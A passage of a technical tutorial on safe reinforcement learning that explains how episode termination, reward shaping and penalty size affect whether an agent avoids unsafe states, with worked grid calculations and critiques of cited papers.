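The agent can do better by walking into the pit because the Q-learning update counts everything after the end of an episode as zero. *ReBound* (2026), which deals with fast driving, describes this effect for collisions, where the estimated return stops at the first crash. Whether stopping helps the agent depends on the return it would otherwise have received. The cell after the slippery one is worth 8 with the goal reward and −2 without it, so ending the episode instead of reaching that cell lowers the agent's return by 8 with the goal reward and raises it by 2 without it.

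In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and show that this is equivalent to a permanent state with reward 0. If all rewards are non-negative and some available action has positive value, the agent avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses an action that leads to certain death whenever one exists.

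Shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to a range of −1 to 0 is therefore enough to reverse the agent's behaviour. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are preferred in a task of fixed length, but it can change this when the agent affects how long the episode lasts. If the step reward on the example grid were +1 instead of −1, an undiscounted agent could keep collecting reward by bumping into a wall forever instead of going to the goal.

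This problem also occurs in imitation learning when the agent learns its reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two effects survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a three-state test for them, in which the agent can either stay until the time limit or leave early. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always favours leaving does badly on the first version and does well on the second for the wrong reason.

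In the opposite case, ending the episode can be a much harsher punishment than the designer wanted. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes fine-tuning a robot policy while an expert stops the robot whenever it goes wrong. Even with the added reward set to zero, treating each stop as the end of the episode made the robot put avoiding stops above everything else, and its success rate collapsed. The solution was to end the episode but keep the estimated value of the next state in the learning target, so the robot no longer lost all future reward each time the expert stepped in.

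### Early-terminated decision processes

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) converts a constrained problem into an ordinary one by ending the episode as soon as the accumulated error exceeds the budget. The agent then moves to an artificial end state and receives a termination reward $r_e$. If the budget is above zero, the agent also needs a counter for the accumulated error, as with any limit that must hold in every episode.

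If $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for the new problem is provably also the best policy for the constrained one. The proof compares the best return among policies that obey the constraint with the best return among policies that break it. Lowering $r_e$ reduces only the second, so the first is higher once $r_e$ is low enough.

The proof assumes deterministic moves, so that a policy either always breaks the constraint or never does. The example grid does not meet this assumption. Its pit already ends the episode, so the grid is already the early-terminated version of the problem, with $r_e = -P$. For a budget of zero, any $r_e$ below −32 correctly gives the long route. For a budget of 0.1, the constrained optimum is the short route, and an $r_e$ below −32 is too low because it still leads to the long one.

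Stopping early can save experience because the agent does not have to explore beyond a violation. For deterministic problems in which the agent cannot leave the unsafe states, Sun and colleagues compare the worst-case return lost during learning with and without termination. The ratio is at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of unsafe ones. With 11 unsafe cells out of 36 the ratio is about 1.4. With a single pit it is 1, so the bound promises no saving.

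The drawback is that the agent sees less of the board. An agent that explores at random from the middle of a maze keeps hitting lava and starting again, so it rarely gets far from the centre. Sun and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps and is meant to help the agent cope with places it has rarely visited. In their mazes, each step has a penalty of 0.1 and each step on the target gives a reward of 30. They set $r_e$ to −10. An episode lasts at most 32 steps, so the step penalties total at most 3.2, and the agent never gains by stepping into the lava to avoid them.

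| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard algorithm | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Early termination with the recurrent network | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The last row combines two changes, so the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from termination alone. In the other tasks, which allow some errors, Sun and colleagues still ended the episode at the first error and got higher reward and lower cost than the methods they compared against. Lowering $r_e$ made the agents more cautious and reduced both their costs and their returns. Sun and colleagues also describe a case where ending the episode at the first error must fail. The agent starts inside a ring of forbidden cells and may cross it once, but if that crossing ends the episode, the agent never learns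 what to do outside.

Ending every episode at the first violation can make a robot too cautious and stops it from learning how to recover. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, instead gives each violation a probability $\delta$ of losing all later rewards, and $\delta$ grows with the severity of the violation. This requires only a small change to an existing algorithm. According to *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), the learner multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$ and replaces the usual end-of-episode flag with $\delta$.

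Because the method multiplies the whole target by $1-\delta$, its effect still depends on the sign of future rewards. Suppose crossing the slippery cell counted as a mild violation with $\delta = 0.25$. The target for a safe crossing would fall from 7 to 5.25. Without the goal reward, it would rise from −3 to −2.25, which would reward the violation. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the simplification as valid only for special cases of constrained learning but sufficient for most robot control.

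### Three unsafe rewards, three routes

A constraint does not necessarily spare the designer from choosing a penalty. Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021), in *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, illustrate this with a grid on which some tiles carry a chance of ending the episode in an unsafe state. Every ordinary move earns −1, there is no goal reward, and entering the unsafe state earns a separate amount, the unsafe reward. The constraint allows a failure probability of up to 0.9. Three routes satisfy it, and the intermediate one is the route that the agent is supposed to find. Their expected returns are:

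| Unsafe reward | Risky route | Intermediate route | Cautious route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **−3** | −3.8 | −8 |
| −10 | −11.75 | **−4.8** | −8 |
| −100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | **−8** |

The bold figure in each row marks the route with the highest return. With an unsafe reward of 0, the agent prefers the risky route because failing is the least penalised way to stop moving. With −100, it takes the cautious route even though the constraint allows a shorter one. Only −10 leads to the intended route, and Van Havermaet and colleagues conclude that the designer "has to know such policy in advance" to choose the number.

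This is a little too strong. Each column of the table follows a straight line whose slope is the route's failure probability (0.875 for the risky route, 0.1 for the intermediate one and 0 for the cautious one). Any unsafe reward between about −42 and −1 would therefore have worked, so a guess could easily have succeeded. (The 42 is not a coincidence, since the intermediate and cautious routes have the same returns as the two routes on the example grid without its goal reward.) But to be sure that a guess lies in this range, a designer needs the returns and risks of all three routes, and with those the designer can already pick the route directly.

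Part of the problem is that the constraint is very loose. A limit of 0.5 would rule out the risky route. An unsafe reward of 0 would then lead to the intermediate route, but −100 would still lead to the cautious one.

### Masking the unsafe reward

Van Havermaet and colleagues propose to leave the unsafe reward out of the learning objective and let the constraint alone control the risk. They start from constrained policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps and tries to keep the expected error within its limit at each one. Replacing the unsafe reward with 0 would not help, because 0 is the best reward available when every move costs something. Their algorithm masks it in two places:

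1. It skips the step into the unsafe state when it estimates how much better an action was than the policy's average.
2. It predicts the reward one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with a separate estimate for each. If an episode ends in failure, the algorithm does not use the missing later rewards to correct these estimates.

The aim is to maximise the return of the trips that avoid failure. On the example grid, this return is 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one. Adding a penalty does not change either return, so only the budget can keep the agent off the short route.

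Masking also leaves the lost goal reward out of the calculation. If the slip probability were 0.6, the short route would return 1.2 on average, less than the long route's 2. A masked agent would still value the short route at 6 and take it if the budget allowed. The constraint therefore has to account for everything the designer dislikes about failure.

Van Havermaet and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks and a foraging task, all with continuous movement, and ran each with 10 random seeds. In the navigation tasks, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal:

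- In LakeWorld, the unsafe reward was −500 and the permitted failure probability 0.8. Both methods met the limit, but the unmasked agent made long detours around the danger. When the unsafe reward was −5,000, it avoided the danger completely, while the masked agent performed as before.
- In CoastWorld, the unsafe reward was 0 and the limit 0.9. The unmasked agent learned to seek out the danger, since 0 was better than any ordinary step. The masked agent took less risk and found a shorter path.
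- In the foraging task, with an unsafe reward of −500 and a limit of 0.9, the agent collects six of eleven patches, and the more valuable ones are mostly riskier. The masked agent went for more valuable patches than the unmasked one.

The main comparison counts only completed trips, which is the quantity that masking is designed to improve. In LakeWorld, the unmasked agent had a lower failure rate and a higher return once the unsafe reward was included. Van Havermaet and colleagues chose extremely loose limits because the difference between the methods is most noticeable there. The experiments support the claim that masking makes the result insensitive to the unsafe reward, but they did not test it under a tighter limit, such as one failure in a hundred. Van Havermaet and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that require some unsafe actions and are better left to replaceable machines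 than to people.

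## Rewarding progress without weakening the penalty

A penalty discourages the agent from entering the pit but does not help it find the goal. If the only other reward is the one at the goal, almost every move earns nothing, and researchers call the reward sparse.

Suppose the designer removes the step reward from the example grid and leaves only the 10 points at the goal. An agent that moves at random reaches the goal in about 13% of episodes and falls into the pit in the rest, so on average it falls almost seven times before it first receives the reward. The value of the goal spreads back only one cell per successful trip, as the error did in the chute. With the same learning rate of 0.5, the entry for the first move of the short route stays at 0 until the fourth successful trip.

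Designers speed up learning with dense rewards, which give the agent feedback on most moves. A simple example is the step reward of −1, which lowers the table value of each move the agent tries below 0, so the agent prefers moves it hasn't tried. But the step reward doesn't indicate which direction is right, and the untried moves include the three that lead into the pit. Designers can also reward the agent for being near the goal or getting nearer (a distance reward), or for reaching a point along the way (a subgoal reward). Either can change which route is best.

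### Loops and risky shortcuts

Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal. Stepping right from the start cell now earns −1 + 3 = 2, and stepping back earns −1. The agent gains a point every two moves by going back and forth, and without a time limit it never has to stop. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent never enters the pit while doing this.

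This happened to an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (1998, quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

On the example grid, the agent gains reward by looping only if the bonus exceeds 2, but a smaller bonus still interferes with the penalty. A bonus of 1 lowers the switching penalty from 32 to 9. On the long route, the agent earns a bonus for each of six moves towards the goal and loses nothing for the first two moves, which lead away from the goal.

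Paying for nearness at every step has the opposite effect. Van Havermaet and colleagues used such a reward in their navigation tasks. Measure distance on the example grid as Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between two cells, and add minus this distance after each move:

- Short route, safe crossing: 6 − (3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = 0
- Short route, fall: −2 − (3 + 4) − P = −9 − P
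- Long route: 2 − (5 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = −24

The short route now averages −0.9 − 0.1P, so the switching penalty is 231. A penalty of 100, three times what was enough before, no longer keeps the agent off the slippery cell. Even at a tenth of this weight, the distance reward raises the switching penalty to about 52.

Subgoals can cause both problems. If the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters row 1, column 3, it can collect points forever by stepping between that cell and the next one. Giving the reward only once removes the incentive to loop, but the state must then include a flag to record that the reward was given. The switching penalty still rises to 59, because only the short route passes through that cell.

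### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that avoids both problems. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

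$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. Without a discount, an agent that walks in a circle receives zero net shaping reward.

With a discount, some idle moves earn a positive shaping reward. If the potential is minus the Manhattan distance and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that bumps into the wall at the start cell, where the potential is −4, receives 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 each time. Over an endless episode, these rewards have a discounted sum of 4. An agent that walks to the goal also collects 4 in total, so bumping into the wall gains nothing extra.

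The effect on the Q-table is equally simple. Klassen subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation and rearranges, which gives

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All four entries of a cell shift by the same amount, so the best move stays the same. The value of any policy in that cell also shifts by this amount, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

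Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that unless the designer knows more about the task, any added reward without this form may lead to a worse policy. Some other bonuses are harmless on a particular grid, but the designer has to check them on that grid.

### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. As Klassen points out, the shaped optimal values are then 0 everywhere, which would make learning easy. A designer who knew that function would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of it. Ng and colleagues, for example, used a grid with a step reward of −1, where moves succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise go in a random direction. Their potential was minus the Manhattan distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

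They handled subgoals on a second grid, where the agent must pick up four flags in order before it goes to the goal. With $n$ flags collected and an estimated $t$ steps for the direct trip to the goal, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

The flags and the goal divide the trip into five legs, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway along the current leg. Each flag raises the potential by $t/5$, so the state has to include the number of flags collected. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the whole history of visited states, which suits rules about what the agent did earlier.

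The potential may also change while the agent learns. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to improve its potential throughout training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) says it is an open question how quickly the potential can change without making learning unstable.

For a fixed potential, the designer can also change the table's initial values instead of the reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the potential added to its initial entries makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward. On the example grid, shaping by minus the Manhattan distance is equivalent to starting all four entries of each cell at minus that distance instead of at 0.

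### The potential of the pit

The telescoped sum still contains the potential of the last state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the start is fixed but the agent influences where the episode ends, so this term can favour one policy over another. Later papers credit Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, with the remedy of giving every terminal state a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects this to the Q-table, where a terminal state's value has to be 0 and so has no initial entry for a potential to change.

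The example grid has two terminal states. With minus the Manhattan distance as the potential, the goal already has potential 0, but the pit is four steps away from it and has −4. Without a discount, the shaping adds the following to each episode:

| Episode | Return before shaping | Shaping, pit at −4 | Shaping, pit at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, safe crossing | 6 | +4 | +4 |
| Short route, fall | −2 − P | 0 | +4 |
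| Long route | 2 | +4 | +4 |

If the pit keeps its potential of −4:

- Short route: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2 − P) = 8.8 − 0.1P
- Long route: 2 + 4 = 6
- Switching penalty: (8.8 − 6) / 0.1 = **28**

If the pit has potential 0:

- Short route: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 − P) = 9.2 − 0.1P
- Long route: 2 + 4 = 6
- Switching penalty: (9.2 − 6) / 0.1 = **32**

When Φ(pit) = −4, an episode that ends in a fall earns 4 fewer points of shaping reward than any other episode, which has the same effect as adding 4 to the penalty. In general, the switching penalty on this grid is 32 + Φ(pit) − Φ(goal).

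This kind of error makes the agent more cautious here, but it can also make an agent less cautious. A designer might estimate the return still to come as 10 minus the distance and correctly set the goal's potential to 0, because nothing follows it. If the designer forgets to do the same for the pit, the pit's potential is 6 and the switching penalty rises to 38. With a penalty of 35, which was enough without shaping, the agent then crosses the slippery cell.

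*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves terminal potentials non-zero. If the only reward is at the goal and all terminal potentials are zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. Non-zero terminal potentials can speed up learning more, but shaping is then no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In a task with a penalty, the designer would have to count the terminal potential as part of that penalty.

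Even with the pit's potential at 0, the guarantee covers only the best policy and doesn't limit how often the agent falls while learning it. The Manhattan distance ignores the walls and the slippery cell. On the agent's first tries from the start, moving right earns −1 + 1 = 0 and moving up earns −1 − 1 = −2, so the shaping steers it towards the slippery cell even when the penalty is large enough to make the long route best. The designer could instead base the potential on the number of moves to the goal along paths that avoid the slippery crossing. The potential is then −8 at the start, −7 one cell up and −9 on the slippery cell. Moving up now earns 0 and moving right earns −2, which steers the agent away from the hazard while it learns. The best policy is the same with either potential.

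### Shaping the error signal on a Colour Bomb grid

The designer can apply the same idea to the error signal. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where Goodall and Belardinelli scored the states of an automaton, the shaped error is

$$e' = e + \gamma\, v(q') - v(q)$$

Goodall and Belardinelli tested this on their own method and on a Q-learning agent that subtracts a fixed multiple of the error from its reward (10 times the error on this task). They count 225 states in the grid, Colour Bomb Gridworld V2, which implies 15 by 15 cells, but they also describe it as 9 by 9. With probability 0.1, a random action replaces the one the agent chose. Entering a coloured goal cell earns 1 point and sends the agent to a random starting cell, and an episode lasts 250 steps. The safety property requires the agent to stay for one more step whenever it enters a cell marked B. Goodall and Belardinelli give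 the property's automaton 22 states when describing the experiment but 4 when describing the grid, so the size of the task is uncertain.

Without shaping, the penalised agent averaged a return of 22.7 and satisfied the safety property in 94.9% of episodes, against a target of 99%. An agent trained with no penalty averaged 32.7 and never satisfied the property. These are averages over the last 100 training episodes of 10 runs.

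The two kinds of shaping then had opposite effects on the penalised agent:

- **Automated shaping**, the rule based on closeness to the forbidden state, made learning unstable. The agent collapsed to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.
- **Cycle-based shaping**, the rule based on the number of steps back to the initial state, improved both safety and reward.

Goodall and Belardinelli show the shaped runs only as learning curves, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They blame the collapse on how sensitive penalised learners are to small changes in the error function and the penalty size.

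Subtracting ten times the shaped error is the same as shaping the reward with potential $-10\,v(q)$. The automated scores are finite, so this shaping should not change which policy is best, apart from a small leftover term when the episode runs out of time. The collapse therefore looks like a failure to learn the best policy rather than a change in which policy is best. Wiewiora's result offers a possible reason. Such shaping is equivalent to starting with pessimistic Q-values for the states near a violation, so the agent may rarely try those states.

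The success of cycle-based shaping is harder to interpret. The method assigns an infinite score to the forbidden state, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Any large finite number used instead would act as an additional penalty on violations, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of earlier feedback.

### A reward in four parts

Shaping leaves the weights of the other rewards to the designer. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive conditions on all of them together for tasks in which the agents must reach a final state, avoid forbidden states and keep some cost low. Their reward is

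$$R = \alpha R_a + \beta R_g + \lambda R_p + \mu R_c$$

| Term | Meaning | On the example grid |
|---|---|---|
| $R_a$ | 1 on reaching an allowed final state | goal reward, $\alpha = 10$ |
| $R_g$ | guidance that grows as the agent gets closer | distance reward |
| $R_p$ | −1 for a violation | penalty, $\lambda = P$ |
| $R_c$ | cost of the move, with $\mu \le 0$ | step reward, $\mu = -1$ |

An episode ends when the agents succeed, commit a violation or run out of time. For an undiscounted task without randomness, the best policy under this reward also solves the original constrained problem if

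$$\lambda > \alpha, \qquad \beta = 0, \qquad \mu > -\frac{\alpha}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest total cost of any trip under some policy that satisfies all the constraints. The condition on $\mu$ ensures that even a trip with total cost $\tau$ has a net reward above 0, so finishing is worthwhile. The condition on $\lambda$ ensures that the penalty for a violation exceeds the reward for success. Guidance has to disappear because it isn't potential-based and could change the best policy.

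But without guidance the reward is sparse again, and the designer doesn't know $\tau$ in advance. Ni and colleagues therefore train in stages, starting with the task of finishing quickly. For that task they use a discount $\gamma < 1$ and allow a little guidance:

$$\lambda > \alpha\gamma^{\,t_c - t_{\max}}, \qquad \beta < \frac{\alpha\,\gamma^{\,t_{\max}}(1-\gamma)^2}{2\rho\,(1-\gamma^{\,t_{\max}})}$$

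Here $t_c$ is the shortest finishing time without the safety constraint, $t_{\max}$ is the time limit, and $\rho$ is a bound on the size of the guidance reward. The first condition makes a penalty at the time limit outweigh a success at the earliest possible time. The second keeps the total effect of guidance below what the agents lose by finishing one step late. The agents first learn the task without the safety constraint, which gives $t_c$, and then with increasingly strict versions of the constraint, which gives $\tau$. By the last stage they can reach the goal safely, so guidance can be dropped.

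Ni and colleagues tested this on three simulated agents that have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The success reward was 10 throughout. For the fastest finish, they set the penalty weight to 12.5 and the guidance weight to 0.035. For the fewest moves, the penalty weight was 10.5, the cost weight −0.12 and the guidance weight 0. They then changed one weight at a time:

| Change | Fastest finish | Fewest moves |
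|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight ten times smaller | more collisions | more collisions |
| Penalty weight ten times larger | more failures to finish, longer times | more moves |
| Guidance weight 0.35 | more failures to finish, longer times | more failures to finish, more moves |
| Guidance weight 0 | similar averages, more variation | (already 0) |
| Cost weight ten times larger | not used | more failures to finish |
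| Cost weight ten times smaller | not used | no reduction in moves |

Each result comes from three random seeds. The recommended weights also beat the environment's original reward, but the two setups also differed in their episode endings and training stages.

The guidance weight of 0.035 doesn't seem to meet the condition it is meant to illustrate. With a discount of 0.99 and a limit of 25 steps, the maximum weight under the condition is 0.00175/$\rho$. The guidance reward is above 1 when the agents succeed, so $\rho$ is also above 1, and 0.035 is more than 20 times the maximum. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the good results suggest that the condition is much stricter than this task requires.

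The advice to fade out guidance applies directly to grids. A reward of minus the distance, with weight $\beta$, raises the switching penalty on the example grid from 32 to 32 + 199β, and the penalty returns to 32 as $\beta$ reaches 0. Potential-based shaping keeps the penalty at 32 without fading, as long as the pit and the goal both have potential 0.

The condition on the penalty doesn't guarantee safety on a grid with slippery cells. The example grid meets the condition on $\mu$, because the long route's step rewards total −8 and the step reward of −1 is above −10/8 = −1.25. If moves were deterministic, any penalty above 10 would satisfy the theorem. At P = 11, however, the short route returns 5.2 − 1.1 = 4.1 and the long one 2, so the agent still takes the short route and falls in one episode out of ten. Ni and colleagues limit their proof to deterministic systems and leave random disturbances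 to future work.

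## How large the penalty must be to guarantee avoidance

On the example grid, the switching penalty is 32 for an agent that begins at the start cell. An agent placed on the slippery cell crosses unless the penalty P exceeds 52, because crossing from there is worth 6.2 − 0.1P, while stepping back and taking the long route is worth −1 + 2 = 1. The designer therefore needs a penalty above 52 to keep the agent out of the pit from every cell.

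That calculation requires knowing the routes and their risks. Three groups of researchers have instead derived penalties from a few general facts about the task, such as the range of the rewards and the time between a mistake and its consequences.

### A charge for every step after failure

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) consider deterministic tasks with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at each step. Discounted to the moment of entry, these penalties total $C/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a penalty of 1 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of 100 on entry.

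Thomas and colleagues assume that any move into an unviable state leads to failure within $H$ steps, whatever the agent does afterwards. The designer needs to know $H$ but not which states are unviable.

The proof compares the best result of a mistake with the worst result of staying safe. After a mistake, the agent earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Multiplying both discounted totals by $1-\gamma$ removes the fractions, and the mistake is the worse choice if

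$$(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} \;-\; \gamma^{H}\,C \;<\; r_{\min}$$

Solving for $C$ gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Under this condition, every safe move has a higher optimal Q-value than every unsafe move from the same state.

The formula holds only if $H$ counts the mistaken move itself. Thomas and colleagues count from the state that the mistake leads to, so their $H$ is one too small. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mistake leads to a state one step away from failure. With $H = 1$, the formula requires $C > 1$. But at $C = 1.5$, an agent that makes the mistake can earn 1 + 0.5 and then lose 0.25 × 1.5/0.5 = 0.75, for a total of 0.75, while a safe agent with the lowest possible rewards gets 0. With $H = 2$, the formula requires $C > 3$, which is enough.

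Thomas and colleagues build this penalty into an algorithm that learns several models of how the agent's moves change its state. The algorithm uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from states the agent has visited. After each episode, it recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, rewards between 0 and 1 would give a $C$ of about 0.106, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6.

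The safety guarantee has stricter requirements for learned models. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must plan for the worst state in the set. Thomas and colleagues found this too cautious in practice and averaged over the models instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, with five random seeds each. It achieved similar or better returns than several model-free methods for safe learning, with a fraction of their violations. The same kind of model-based learner without a penalty learned about as efficiently but had more violations. When they set $C$ by hand, larger values reduced violations but made the return grow more slowly.

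They also sketch an extension to random moves, which they did not test. In it, a move counts as unsafe if its lowest achievable failure probability is at least $p$, and they assume that such a move leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of the resulting conditions on $C$ has $q\gamma^H - p$ in the denominator, so it makes sense only if $q$ exceeds $p$. This is possible in tasks with a gap between safe and risky moves, although a note in the derivation wrongly states that $q$ can never exceed $p$, which would make the bound useless. On the example grid, every move that carries any unavoidable risk has a failure probability of at least 0.1, so $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.01$ are possible. As $p$ approaches 0, the required $C$ grows roughly in proportion to $1/q$, much as the switching penalty grows when slips become rarer.

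### A finite threshold in deterministic systems

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, in deterministic systems, a large enough penalty guarantees safety without making the agent worse at its task than avoiding every failure requires. They apply a single penalty when the agent reaches failure and assume that every unviable state leads to failure within $T$ steps. Above a finite threshold, every optimal policy for the penalised reward avoids failure from every state where avoidance is possible, and has the highest return of all policies that do so.

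For discrete time steps, a sufficient penalty is anything above

$$P_{\text{suff}} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\,r_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{m_U - m_V}{\gamma} - v_{\min}\right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings, with values for a task whose rewards lie between −1 and 0:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | 0.9 |
| $T$ | most steps from an unviable state to failure | 3 or 20 |
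| $r_U$ | highest reward in an unviable state | 0 |
| $m_U$ | highest reward for a move after which failure is unavoidable | 0 |
| $m_V$ | lowest reward for a move after which failure is still avoidable | −1 |
| $v_{\min}$ | lowest value of a viable state under the best safe policy | −10 |

The bracketed term is 0 + 1/0.9 + 10 ≈ 11.11. The threshold is therefore 11.11/0.9³, or about 15, if failure follows within 3 steps, and 11.11/0.9²⁰, or about 91, if it can take 20 steps.

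The proof again compares a mistake with a safe move:

1. A mistaken move earns at most $m_U$ and leads to an unviable state. From there, the agent can collect $r_U$ at most $T+1$ times, and the discount reduces the penalty to no less than $\gamma^T$ times its full size.
2. A safe move earns at least $m_V$ and leads to a state worth at least $v_{\min}$.
3. If the best result of the mistake is worse than the worst result of the safe move, no optimal policy makes the mistake. Solving this inequality for the penalty gives the formula.

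The penalty can exceed the threshold by any amount because a safe policy never incurs it. Raising the penalty lowers the value of unviable states and leaves the values of all other states unchanged, so the best safe policy stays the same.

The bound of Thomas and colleagues gives the same numbers once $H$ includes the mistaken move. For $H = 4$ and $H = 21$, it requires charges of 1.52 and 9.14 per step, equivalent to single penalties of 15.2 and 91.4. (Both versions apply the penalty one step after the move into failure. A penalty charged on that move, as on the example grid, can be smaller by a factor of $\gamma$.)

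### Why delay makes the threshold grow exponentially

With a discount of 0.9, each extra step between the mistake and the penalty makes the penalty count for 10% less when the agent chooses. After 21 steps, a penalty of 91 counts for 10, which is the amount the agent could save by making the mistake in this example.

A discount factor closer to 1 slows this growth but makes a long series of step costs weigh more. If a safe agent can lose 1 point per step forever, its value is −10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and −100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The thresholds are then:

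| Steps from an unviable state to failure | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 104 |
| 20 | 91 | 123 |
| 50 | 2,156 | 167 |

The larger discount factor needs the larger penalty when failure comes quickly, and the smaller one when it comes slowly.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the growth with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls. They solve this example in continuous time, where the threshold is

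$$\tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T/\tau} - \tau$$

Here $L$ is the length of the shelf, $v$ is the robot's speed, and $\tau$ is the time scale of the discount. With $L = 1$, $v = 0.2$ and $\tau = 1$, the penalty must be about 4.4 if a fall lasts 1 unit of time and about 295 if it lasts 5. This threshold is exact, but the general formula gives a penalty that suffices and may be larger than necessary.

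Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two linked unviable states. In the chute example from the section on error signals, this means penalising the first chute cell instead of the pit. For the task in the table of symbols, if the fall takes 20 steps, penalising the agent as soon as failure becomes unavoidable would lower the threshold from 91 to 11. As before, this is difficult because the designer has to know which states are unviable.

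### Rewards that raise the threshold

The other terms in the formula depend on the rewards. Positive rewards in unviable states raise the threshold because the agent can collect them before it fails. Negative rewards in viable states can also raise it because they make staying safe less attractive. Negative rewards in unviable states and positive rewards in viable states never raise it.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simplified satellite that moves towards or away from a planet. Failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. They divided position and velocity into a grid of 401 by 301 states, used a discount of 0.6, and searched for the smallest whole-number penalty that was large enough for three rewards:

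| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target position with zero velocity, 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
| 1 near the target position at any velocity | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

The first reward needs almost no penalty because a satellite that is bound to fail can never collect it. The second needs a larger penalty because it also rewards a satellite that passes the target too fast to avoid failure. The low discount factor raises the required penalty further, since a delay of ten steps divides the penalty's weight by about 165.

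A distance reward on a grid can have the same effect as the second satellite reward. If a chute runs towards the goal, the agent earns more for each cell it passes on the way into the pit. Potential-based shaping with terminal potentials of 0 avoids this problem.

### What slips change

The example grid doesn't meet the assumption of deterministic moves, but it still has a finite threshold. A finite grid has finitely many deterministic policies, so those that risk the pit all have a failure probability above some fixed positive amount. A large enough penalty therefore outweighs any return they gain.

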